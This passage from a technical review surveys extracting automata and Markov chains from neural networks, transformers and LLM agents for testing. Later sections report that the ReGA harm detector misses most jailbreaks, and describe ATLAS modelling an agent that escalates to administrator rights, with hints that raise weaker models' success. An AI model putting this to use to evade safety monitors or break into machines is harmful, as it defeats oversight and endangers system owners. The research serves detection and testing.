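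The extracted automaton could still match the transformer if the transformer classified nearly every word the same way. For example, if the transformer rejected 99.6% of the test words, a one-state automaton that rejects everything would agree with it on 99.6% of them without capturing any structure. Half the test words are in the language, so such a transformer would be right about half the time, as this one was. The partition method is also known to stop too early, at one or two states. This explanation fits the figures well, but the table doesn't show how often each model accepts, so one of the figures could also be wrong.

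Agreement can be corrected for this effect. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, is

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement that two unrelated models would reach if each gave the two answers as often as these do. In the example above, *p* and *e* are both 0.996, so κ is 0. A tester can get much the same protection by reporting agreement separately for the words the transformer accepts and the words it rejects.

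The same doubt applies to the figures between 69% and 76%. If a transformer accepts three quarters of the test words, an automaton that accepts every word scores 75%. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the figures with 50%, the score for random guessing, and conclude that the automata capture part of what the transformers learned.

For languages that the transformers learned poorly, the extracted automata had around 30 states, although the intended languages typically need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as evidence that the transformers memorised long patterns instead of learning the rule. However, L* queries the RNN and adds states to fit its answers, so some or all of the extra states may come from places where the RNN failed to imitate the transformer. A tester therefore has to check any fault the automaton suggests by running the word on the transformer itself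 before reporting it.

### Extracting without the intermediate RNN

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) consider the RNN unnecessary and apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to transformers. For each word the search reaches, they run the transformer on the whole word and take the vector just before the final output layer. The transformer doesn't compute this vector from the previous one, but the method can still work because it uses the partition only to find counterexamples.

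The transformers had one layer and were trained on words of 32 symbols to output the correct automaton state after every symbol, then tested on words of 100. The extracted models were Moore machines, which are like DFAs except that each state can have any label, not only "accept" or "reject". Across three training runs on each of seven languages, the method recovered the intended machine in 19 of 21 cases, mostly in under 0.3 seconds.

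Two of those 19 successes were for parity, and they should count as failures for testing. The parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and they were right only 46% of the time over the last ten positions of the test words. The extraction still returned the correct two-state machine for parity in two of the three runs. Averaged over all three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on just under 50% of those last positions. The search ended too early, as it did on the one-number network.

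The method revealed more when the transformers had learned a simple wrong rule. Adriaensen and Maene trained some of them only on words that belong to the language, so the transformer for the language of words made entirely of 1s never saw a 0. Its accuracy on the last ten positions of the test words was 0%. The reason was visible in the extracted machine, which matched the transformer perfectly and had no dead-end state for words that have already broken the rule.

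It is harder to show that internal vectors form meaningful states in a transformer than in a recurrent network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that in the easiest of three settings, clusters of vectors from an untrained transformer gave nearly the same transitions as clusters from a trained one.

Extraction from outputs alone avoids this question. The winning entry in the TAYSIR competition treated every network as a black box. In the list published by Eyraud and colleagues, network 7 in the yes-or-no track is a transformer with one block, six attention heads and vectors of 12 numbers. Its inputs are words over 64 symbols, and it was 100% accurate on its task. Muškardin and colleagues extracted a two-state automaton from it. That automaton made no errors on the hidden test set, and neither did the automata from the other two leading entries. The organisers' baseline,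 which clusters hidden states, has no published result for this network, although it has one for every other network in the track.

This shows that a transformer architecture does not in itself prevent extraction, but this case was easy. The organisers had chosen the transformer that needed the least computation among those with an error below 2%, and few automata are simpler than one with two states. A perfect score on a test set also doesn't rule out rare faults, as the harder search on task 2 showed.

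Black-box extraction also works for nested languages. In a balanced-brackets experiment by da Silva and Yovine, part of work in progress from November 2026, a learner that queried only properly nested words needed 136 queries and produced a tree automaton with two states. When badly nested words were included, it needed 13,594 queries and produced an automaton with 53 states. The wrongly accepted words were split fairly evenly between those with too many closing brackets and those with too many opening ones. The two resulting grammars agreed on every properly nested word in the sample, so a tester who compared them only on such words would have missed the fault.

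Da Silva and Yovine also tried a second transformer in which each symbol attends only to earlier symbols, as in most language models. This transformer rejected every non-empty word in their sample, and the method correctly extracted an automaton with a single state. Because running the transformers took so much computation, even with only two symbols, they set the tolerated error and risk at 0.05, compared with 0.005 for their artificial targets.

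### The cost of a large vocabulary

These experiments need a modest number of queries because their alphabets are small. With *k* states and *a* symbols, L* fills *ka* + 1 rows for each suffix. The table below gives the number of queries for ten suffixes, ignoring the few words that occur more than once.

| Symbols or tokens | States | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2,010 |
| 64 | 100 | 64,010 |
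| 50,000 | 100 | 50,000,010 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | about 25 billion |

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is realistic for a language model. At a thousand queries a second, 50 million queries take about 14 hours, which is slow but possible for a small model. But 100 states are unlikely to describe a language model well. An automaton may need a separate state for each token just to remember the previous one, as in the last row. At the same speed, the queries in that row would take more than nine months. These figures exclude the search for counterexamples. Random sequences of tokens are mostly gibberish, so agreement on them would be weak evidence of agreement on ordinary text.

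Vocabulary size is a separate problem from architecture. An RNN would need just as many queries as a transformer with the same vocabulary, and a transformer that reads only 0s and 1s needs few. A tester can shrink the vocabulary by restricting the test to a few dozen tokens or by grouping tokens into categories, but the automaton then describes the model only on those tokens or at the level of those categories.

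Agarwal and colleagues meet a similar limit with a different kind of automaton. They rewrite attention as an RNN and propose extracting a weighted automaton, which assigns a number to each sequence of tokens. Their method fills a table with the model's output for every prefix of up to θ tokens followed by every suffix of up to θ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries at θ = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ at θ = 2. They call this exponential growth a computational barrier and have not tried the method on real transformers. They suggest estimating the automaton from a random part of the table, which might help if the full table is highly redundant.

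### What transformers can compute

Even with an efficient way to extract automata, the result would depend on whether transformers behave like automata. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, survey the fast-growing theory on this question. Many results concern hard attention, where each attention head puts all its weight on one position instead of averaging over many. Hahn proved in 2020 that certain transformers of this kind cannot recognise parity. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) extends this result to transformers that generate text, but includes the caveat that results about accepting and rejecting words don't always carry over to language models.

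Agarwal and colleagues cite a more general result that one type of hard-attention transformer recognises exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages whose automata never have to count in cycles, which excludes parity because its automaton counts in cycles of two. If the transformer is also given each position's place in a repeating cycle, it can recognise some further languages.

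These results fit the table from Zhang and colleagues well, although BERT uses ordinary soft attention. The five languages their transformers failed to learn all require keeping track of a remainder that symbols anywhere in the word can change. Divisibility by 2 or 4, which the transformers learned perfectly, depends only on the last one or two binary digits. Repetitions of *aa* and *abab* involve cycles, but the position of the last symbol shows whether the length is right.

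Soft attention is more powerful. Adriaensen and Maene cite a proof by Chiang and Cholak that soft-attention transformers can express parity, but also several experiments in which training failed to produce one that recognised it reliably. Success depends partly on how much information training provides. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, gave transformers the correct automaton state after every symbol and got much better results. They trained networks of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including parity, with sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. When they hid many of the states during training on one of the harder automata, the transformers often failed, while LSTMs still learned it.

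### Shortcuts that skip the states

The transformers in these experiments had far fewer layers than their inputs had symbols, so they couldn't have moved through the automaton's states one layer at a time. Liu and colleagues call a solution that needs far fewer layers than symbols a shortcut, and prove that one exists for every finite automaton. Their general construction treats each symbol as a function that maps each state to the next. The first layer combines the functions of neighbouring symbols into functions for pairs, the second combines pairs into blocks of four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 symbols, because 2⁷ is 128.

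Some automata have much shorter shortcuts. For parity, a single layer is enough. Attention averages over the whole word to get the number of 1s, and the rest of the layer converts that number into "even" or "odd". Many other automata also need only a fixed number of layers, however long the word is. The exceptions are automata whose symbols rearrange the states in particularly complicated ways. No fixed number of layers is enough for these unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

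A transformer that counts in this way has to learn whether each number is even or odd, so it may fail on numbers it has rarely seen. In random words of 100 symbols, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on parity fell when test words had unusually many or few 1s. It also dropped sharply on words longer than those used in training. Shifting the position marks at random during training helped with longer words but did not solve the problem. LSTMs stayed perfectly accurate in all these tests.

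This undermines coverage based on the automaton. The word 0101 takes all four transitions of the parity automaton, but what matters for this kind of transformer is the number of 1s. A tester would do better to cover many counts, including ones rare in the training data, although this requires knowing or guessing which shortcut the transformer uses. Liu and colleagues examined the attention patterns of some trained networks and found heads that add up evenly over the whole prefix, but they do not claim that the networks follow their constructions exactly.

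An automaton may also be the wrong kind of model to extract. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP (2026)* instead extracts short programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble the layers of a transformer. It reports that transformers that keep working on longer inputs often implement simple RASP programs. Each transformer was trained on a single artificial task, and it is not known whether language models contain similar programs. A program that counts the 1s would show a tester the fault more directly than a two-state automaton.

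### Writing down the intermediate states

A transformer can follow an automaton step by step if it writes the current state into its own output. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write the state after each symbol. They also made attention favour recent positions, so that each new state would depend mainly on the last recorded state and the next symbol. These transformers stayed accurate on longer words and on words with unusual numbers of 1s, as the LSTMs did.

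In this case the text serves as the hidden state, and a tester can read it directly. However, Liu and colleagues trained the transformers on the correct states and deliberately weakened attention to distant symbols. A language model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary prose may leave out some of the information it uses, and it can still attend to the entire prompt, so two identical written states can lead to different answers. Written reasoning can improve a model's state tracking without giving the tester a complete state to extract.

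### State-space models

State-space models bring back the kind of hidden state that the older methods need. They are recurrent networks that researchers have proposed as a faster alternative to transformers, and Mamba is the best-known family. *Drama (2024)*, which uses Mamba in reinforcement learning, gives the basic update as

*H*ₜ = *AH*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ

The hidden state *H* has the same size however long the sequence is, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the current input. A tester can therefore partition the space of hidden states, follow the transitions and search for counterexamples as with an RNN. If the model has several layers, the tester has to combine their hidden states into one vector, because no single layer's state is complete by itself.

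The hidden state may still not behave much like the states of an automaton. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that Mamba and similar models have much the same theoretical limits as transformers and cannot solve some simple state-tracking problems. Mamba-style models also performed poorly on such problems in their experiments. They call the state in these models "an illusion" because of these limits on what the models can compute, but the models still have a state vector that extraction can use.

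*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn) classes Mamba among the models that never multiply the hidden state by a negative number, and links these models to the star-free languages. The sign matters in the one-number network because the negative multiplier sends *h* back and forth across 0.5. With a positive multiplier, a long run of 1s could only move *h* steadily in one direction. Some newer designs allow negative multipliers, but results from Chung and colleagues suggest that errors can still build up on long words. A faithful automaton for such a model would need enough states to reproduce those errors, and might be far larger than the automaton for the intended language.

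Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) prove in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* that a state-space model can reproduce any Moore machine exactly. But in their construction, each input has to encode the machine's current state as well as the next symbol, so something outside the basic update must supply that state. When they trained state-space models from random weights, the models needed far more data than automata learning did and failed to learn the state structure. Training was two to five times faster on a related but harder task when they initialised the models from an automaton learned by L* or a similar algorithm. This may be a better way to get a model with recognisable states than extracting them after training, but it only helps testers who can influence training.

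## Probabilistic state models of language models and agents

After each prefix, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including one that ends the text. An automaton that only accepts or rejects cannot represent this output. Converting each probability to a yes or no, for example by accepting tokens above 1%, would hide a change such as an insult's probability rising from 2% to 60%. Researchers therefore extract automata with numerical weights. This works reasonably well for small networks. For large language models, researchers have either restricted the output to a few symbols or built Markov chains from the model's internal activations, with no symbols on the transitions.

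### Automata that give probabilities

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a DFA in which every state has a probability for each next symbol and for stopping, instead of an "accept" or "reject" label. Each pair of state and symbol still has only one next state. A PDFA based on parity might look like this.

| State | Next symbol 0 | Next symbol 1 | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.5, stay in "even" | 0.4, go to "odd" | 0.1 |
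| odd | 0.2, stay in "odd" | 0.5, go to "even" | 0.3 |

The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities along its path. For the word 01, this is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) is more general because one symbol can lead to several states at once and the weights need not be probabilities. A WFA consists of a vector *I* of initial weights, a vector *F* of final weights and a matrix *E* for each symbol. The weight of the word *ab* is *I E*ₐ *E*ᵦ *F*, where *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ are the matrices for *a* and *b*. Eyraud and colleagues give an example of a WFA with two states, *q*₀ and *q*₁, that starts in *q*₀ with weight 1 and can stop only in *q*₁, with weight 1/4.

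| From | *a* to *q*₀ | *a* to *q*₁ | *b* to *q*₀ | *b* to *q*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*₀ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| *q*₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Reading *a* turns the initial weights (1, 0) into (1/2, 1/6), and reading *b* turns those into (1/24, 5/24). Multiplying the second number by 1/4 gives the word *ab* a weight of 5/96, or about 0.05.

After reading *a*, this automaton has some weight in both states, so a tester cannot tell which one the test has visited. State coverage makes sense for a PDFA, but for a WFA it needs a further rule to determine which states count as visited.

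### Queries with a tolerance

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* to extract PDFAs from language models. Ordinary L* creates a new state whenever two prefixes get different answers. A trained network seldom gives exactly the same probabilities after two different prefixes, so L* could keep adding states forever. The adapted version treats two sets of probabilities as equal if each pair of corresponding probabilities differs by at most a tolerance *t*.

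Each cell of the table holds the probability of the last token given everything before it. Whole-word probabilities would not work, because nearly all long words have probabilities close to 0 and would count as equal.

The tolerance makes matching non-transitive, a problem that L* did not have. Suppose *t* is 0.1 and the network gives a token the probabilities 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 after three different prefixes. The first prefix matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for grouping the prefixes into states.

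1. Form initial groups of prefixes with nearly equal rows.
2. Split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol.
3. Split the groups further until every two members of a group are within *t* of each other.
4. Repeat step 2, because step 3 may have left a group with two different next groups for one symbol.

Each final group becomes a state, and its probabilities are averages over its members, weighted toward more likely prefixes. To look for counterexamples, the method samples words (up to 500 in these experiments) from both the network and the automaton and compares their next-token probabilities after every prefix.

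The user can stop the extraction at any time, and the automaton will be within *t* of the network after every prefix in the table. But small differences at each step can compound over a whole word. If the network gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.5 and the automaton gives each 0.6, the word is about 38 times as likely under the automaton.

The method also ignores rare continuations. In most of the experiments, it added a new prefix to the table only if the prefix's last token had a probability of at least 1%. Weiss and colleagues explain that networks seldom learn a probability of exactly 0, so tokens that should be impossible can lead to many "junk" states. Leaving out these states keeps the automaton small. But a forbidden token with a probability of 0.5% may be the fault a tester is looking for, and the automaton will not show what the network does after it.

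### Spectral extraction and regression

Spectral extraction builds a WFA from a table called a Hankel matrix. Its rows are prefixes, its columns are suffixes, and each cell holds the probability that the network gives to the prefix followed by the suffix. In the parity example, the empty word has probability 0.1 and the word 1 has 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the row for the empty prefix begins 0.1, 0.12. The row for the prefix 0 begins with half those values, 0.05, 0.06, because 0 has probability 0.5 and leads back to "even". Every row is a multiple of one of two rows, one for each state. A real network's rows fit this pattern only approximately, so the method uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest components of the matrix and keeps one for each state the user wants. The resulting WFA can give some words negative weights, and its weights may not add up to 1, even when the network's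 own outputs are proper probabilities.

Also in 2019, Okudono and colleagues kept the equivalence queries and extended the 2018 partition method to WFAs. Their method uses regression to estimate the automaton's weights from the network's hidden state, instead of partitioning the hidden states. A disagreement between the estimate and the automaton suggests where to search for a counterexample.

### How closely these automata match small networks

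Weiss and colleagues tested their method on two-layer LSTMs. The table shows how often the automaton's most likely next token differed from the network's, a direct measure of fidelity. SPiCe is an earlier next-symbol prediction competition. An *n*-gram model predicts the next token from the last *n* − 1 tokens, and Weiss and colleagues built theirs by counting tokens in samples from the network.

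| Data | Symbols | L* with tolerance | Spectral | *n*-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1, artificial | 20 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2, artificial | 10 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4, natural language | 33 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6, software | 60 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |
| SPiCe 10, biology | 20 | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% |
| Cycle of nine states | 2 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |

The method exactly recovered the cycle and two other small automata whose behavior can depend on input from arbitrarily far back. On real-world data, it did clearly worse than *n*-grams, even when its automaton had about 5,000 states. This matters for coverage because an *n*-gram model's states are short sequences of tokens, which a tester can list and cover without extracting anything. On the natural-language data, those states described the network much better than the extracted automaton did.

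The figure for SPiCe 1 also depends heavily on the tolerance. With *t* = 0.1, the search for counterexamples accepted a single-state automaton that disagreed with the network on 37.6% of predictions. Halving *t* and keeping rare continuations gave an automaton with 152 states and the 9.3% in the table. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the extraction ends too quickly.

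### TAYSIR's language-model track

The TAYSIR competition had a second track with ten language models, nine of them recurrent and one a transformer. The organisers scored each entry on memory use, running time and mean squared error against the network's own outputs. Their baseline used spectral extraction.

The winners, Muškardin and colleagues, turned the numbers back into a finite set of labels so that they could use ordinary automata learning. They ran the network on the validation data, sorted the outputs, cut the sorted list into groups of equal size and labelled each group with its average. In their example, nine outputs form three groups:

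- 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, with the label 0.015
- 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, with the label 0.45
- 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95, with the label 0.83

Every later output gets the nearest label, so 0.3 becomes 0.45. L* or a similar algorithm then learns a Moore machine whose states carry these labels. The bins avoid the grouping problem that the tolerance caused, because each output has exactly one label. But two outputs with different labels can be closer together than two with the same label. In the example, 0.7 and 0.95 share a label, while 0.5 and 0.7 get different ones.

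Muškardin and colleagues used 10 to 20 bins on nine of the ten tasks and 200 on the other. They expected predicting the right bin to matter more than having many bins. Their machines had between 55 and 1,412 states, and the largest came from the eight-layer transformer, which read 33 different symbols. The team ranked first on nine tasks. Their error was about 250 times smaller than the baseline's on one recurrent network, but only 28% smaller on the transformer.

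These errors are hard to interpret. Eyraud and colleagues note that the squared errors were extremely small, and multiplied them by a different constant for each task so that the errors would affect the score at all. If a network's outputs are all close to 0, an automaton that always returns a number close to 0 will have a tiny error.

Two results suggest that this happened. For an LSTM trained on the SPiCe 4 data, the winners' machine had 123 states and an error of almost zero. Weiss and colleagues had extracted a 4,999-state automaton from another LSTM trained on the same data, and it still chose a different next token than the network 30% of the time. The networks differed, but the gap probably comes mostly from what each study measured. A tester who cares about the text a model produces should compare next-token predictions.

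### Restricting a language model's output

L* is impractical with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) makes the problem smaller by limiting what GPT-2 may write. An automaton called the guide lists the symbols allowed at each step. The method sets the probability of every other symbol to 0 and rescales the probabilities of the allowed symbols to add up to 1. It can also keep only the few most likely symbols. The learner then extracts a PDFA from the combination of GPT-2 and the guide.

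The method treats two sets of probabilities as equal if they round to the same fixed levels. The experiment on numbers below uses 100 levels. As with TAYSIR's bins, this sorts the sets into distinct groups. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) generalises L* to any such grouping of probability distributions.

If the guide rules out a symbol after some prefix, the model's behavior after that symbol doesn't matter. Two prefixes that differ only in such behavior can share a state, and the learner can skip the queries that would tell them apart. On random automata with about 1,000 states, this made learning about 24 times as fast as with the standard algorithm.

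One experiment tested GPT-2 for gender bias. The guide made the model continue "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and the method kept the two most likely fields. The answers depended on how the tokenizer split the text into tokens. For example, "medicine" is a single token with a space in front, but three tokens without it: "med", "ic" and "ine".

| | With leading space | Without leading space |
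|---|---|---|
| The man | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Engineering is among the top two fields only for the man under one setting and only for the woman under the other. A tester who tried just one setting could report a bias that the other reverses. The automaton describes the model, the tokenizer and the guide together, so a surprising result may come from any of them.

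In another experiment, Carrasco and colleagues measured the extracted PDFA's fidelity to GPT-2. They had GPT-2 write 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 using only the ten digits, and compared these with numbers drawn from the PDFA. Three statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets, with *p*-values from 0.49 to 0.86. This is good agreement, but it doesn't prove that the distributions are the same. With samples of this size, one of the tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, will usually miss a gap of less than about two percentage points between the cumulative distributions.

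They then expanded the alphabet from ten symbols to all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits, and gave the learner 300 seconds instead of 30. The PDFA still matched GPT-2 when they sorted the numbers into ten bins, which in effect compares only the first digit. With 20 bins the difference was highly significant, as it was for the lengths of the numbers. The match therefore failed with an alphabet of only about 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary.

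Carrasco and colleagues did not measure test coverage, but they could have, because a PDFA has definite states and a symbol on every transition. The resulting figure would measure only how thoroughly a test suite had tested GPT-2 at writing numbers.

### Markov chains over activations: LUNA

The alternative is to keep the whole vocabulary but leave the transitions unlabeled by tokens, as in DeepStellar's Markov chain for RNNs. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to large language models. They record the output of every layer for each token, which comes to 131,072 numbers per token in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model (32 layers of 4,096 numbers each). They reduce these with PCA, then divide the result with a grid or by clustering.

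Depending on the settings, the clustered versions have 200, 400 or 600 states, and the grids have from 125 to about 577 billion possible boxes, though a text can visit only a tiny share of the largest grid. *LUNA* builds either a DTMC or a hidden Markov model, which assumes that unseen states produce the observed ones. The Markov assumption is a simplification in both, since a transformer's next step also uses the keys and values stored from earlier tokens.

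To detect false answers, *LUNA* scores each state by the average truthfulness of the labelled answers that passed through it. A new answer's score is the average over the states it visits. For example, the model's answer "Water vapor is denser than air" scored 0.04, which marked it as probably false. To detect adversarial inputs or text in an unusual style, *LUNA* averages the transition probabilities instead, assuming that unusual inputs take rare transitions.

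Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The best detection result they highlight is an AUC of 0.83 for adversarial inputs. They also tested whether the transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases. The share of settings with a significant difference ranged from 20% for false answers to general questions to 64% for faulty code. Chance alone would give about 5%, so the chains do capture some real difference. But many settings fail on any given task, and a tester needs labelled examples to find one that works.

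One of *LUNA*'s quality measures, called "coverage", counts the states and transitions in the test data that are missing from the chain. A low count means that the chain is reasonably complete, not that a test suite is thorough. None of *LUNA*'s twelve measures checks whether the chain predicts the model's next token, and the chain could not predict it directly because its transitions are not labelled with tokens. The chain's fidelity to the language model, in the sense used for DFAs and PDFAs, is therefore unknown.

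### PoLLMgraph and false statements

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, present PoLLMgraph, which uses similar states for one task, detecting answers that state something false. Its simpler version learns two Markov chains from labelled examples, one from true answers and one from false ones. For a new answer with the states *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, it computes

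P(*y*) × P(*o*₁ | *y*) × P(*o*₂ | *o*₁, *y*) × … × P(*o*ₙ | *o*ₙ₋₁, *y*)

once with *y* meaning "true" and once with *y* meaning "false", and picks the larger. The other version uses a hidden Markov model. Both need fewer than 100 labelled examples.

Zhu and colleagues compared them with five existing detectors on four 13-billion-parameter models. The table gives each method's range of AUCs across the four models, using the method's best version for each model.

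| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing detector | 0.64–0.67 | 0.64–0.67 |
| PoLLMgraph, Markov chain | 0.71–0.73 | 0.64–0.69 |
| PoLLMgraph, hidden Markov model | 0.84–0.88 | 0.72–0.75 |

The hidden Markov model is clearly the best on both sets of questions, although its lead is much smaller on HaluEval. The order of the states may not explain its success. To simplify the formula when scoring an answer, PoLLMgraph assumes that each hidden state depends only on whether the answer is true, and no longer on the state before it, so shuffling the answer's states would not change its score. The plain Markov chain does take order into account, and it performs much worse. Much of the useful information may therefore lie in which states an answer visits.

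These AUCs do not show how closely the chain follows the language model, or how much of the chain a test suite has reached.

### ReGA and harmful requests

Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) argue in *ReGA* that automata with a transition for every token are not feasible for large language models because the vocabulary is too large. They also consider *LUNA*'s chains too big, which they attribute to the attempt to model everything at once. ReGA models only whether a text is harmful.

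1. Collect safe and harmful prompts, along with the same prompts followed by answers. The default is 256 safe and 64 harmful examples of each kind.
2. Record the activations in the model's middle layer and use PCA to keep the eight directions in which they vary most.
3. Group the results into 32 states with k-means. Each state's score is the share of its examples that are safe.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the safe examples only, so that a harmful text will tend to take improbable transitions.
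5. For a new text, add up the scores of the last few states and the probabilities of the transitions between them. Block the text if the total is below a threshold.

In one example, a user requests a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and ReGA scores the last five states. The first three score 0.92 each. The last two score only 0.12 each, because by then the model has processed the part of the request that gives the script's purpose. The state scores add up to 3.0 and the four transition scores to 1.8, for a total of 4.8. This is below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA blocks the request.

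On new examples from its two training datasets, ReGA's AUC for prompts averaged 0.975 over six models. State scores alone gave 0.920 and transitions alone 0.865, so adding transitions to the state scores improved the AUC here. Wei and colleagues also compared ReGA with other detectors on prompts from outside those datasets. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Ordinary prompts let through |
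|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 97% |
| Chain built in the style of *LUNA* | 21% | 87% |
| Neural classifier on the same activations | 56% | 99% |
| The language model itself as judge | 50% | 64% |

ReGA did better than the *LUNA*-style chain on both measures, so focusing on one property clearly helped. The comparison with the neural classifier is less certain, because ReGA blocked more of the harmful prompts but also more of the ordinary ones. The difference between them may depend partly on where each method's threshold is set.

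ReGA did badly on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safety training. It caught 35% of them on average, and only 14% of those in WildJailbreak, a varied collection of them. Wei and colleagues describe this as useful protection, but for testers it is probably also a warning about coverage. A jailbreak that ReGA misses has passed through states and transitions that look safe. A suite of ordinary prompts could visit all those states without including anything like the jailbreak. Wei and colleagues don't report a test suite's coverage or how closely the chain matches the model.

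### Models learned from an agent's actions

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as commands on a computer, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from these actions and results without looking inside the model. The method therefore needs no hidden state and avoids the model's huge vocabulary, but somebody has to decide which actions count as the same.

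*ATLAS* leaves that decision to a language model. The model reads the records of all the runs, proposes categories for the actions and results, and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then assigns an action category and a result category to every step of each run. For example, a command that lists the user's administrator rights might get the result category EXPLOITABLE_SUDO, meaning that the agent has found rights it can abuse.

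Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, turns the labelled runs into a chain. It arranges them in a tree, where runs share a branch until their steps differ, and merges points from which the runs continue in statistically similar ways. Each state is labelled with a pair of categories, but two states can have the same pair if different behaviour tends to follow them. States therefore depend on what happens next, as in a minimal DFA, whereas *LUNA* and *ReGA* group activations that are close together.

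Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested *ATLAS* on an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. The agent used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also did the labelling. It made 20 attempts of up to 20 steps on each of 12 machines. In the chain for one machine, the agent succeeded immediately in only 30% of cases after finding the rights it needed, and otherwise carried on exploring. This finding is easy to understand and would be hard to get from a single run. But if the 30% comes from 20 visits to that state, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

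The chains can still be large, so *ATLAS* also simplifies them. On one machine, keeping only the shortest paths to success and removing loops reduced a chain from 57 states to 7. The shorter chain shows that the crucial step was reading the command history. Another method, which merges states that can reach one another, reduced a different chain from 41 states to 7, but it hid an important step inside one of the merged states.

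The main experiment tested whether the chains could help weaker models. Two small models attacked the same 12 machines five times each, with different kinds of hints drawn from the chains.

| Hints | Successes with 8 billion parameters | Successes with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Most common path to success | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Short summary by a stronger model | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
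| Longer guide by a stronger model | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| One suggestion at each step | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

In the last row, the program follows the agent's position in the chain and suggests a single next action. The large improvement suggests that the chains contain useful information about how to succeed. But the program also discourages repetition and detects dead ends, which may account for some of the improvement. The hints also came from runs on the same machines, so the experiment does not show whether a chain would help on a new machine.

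A chain's advice can be good even if the chain describes the original agent poorly. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not report how well a chain learned from some of the runs predicted the rest, which would have measured its fidelity. They also did not measure coverage, though the readable labels would make gaps easier to understand than in a chain of activations. As with DeepStellar's chain, the list of items to cover would leave out anything missing from the recorded runs. The list would also depend on the machine under attack, because each transition reflects both the agent's choice and the machine's response.

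Related work from 2026 uses similar chains while agents are running. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe ProbGuard as monitoring agents for safety and Trace2Chain as measuring their reliability. Both define their states in advance, whereas *ATLAS* infers its states from what the agent does next.
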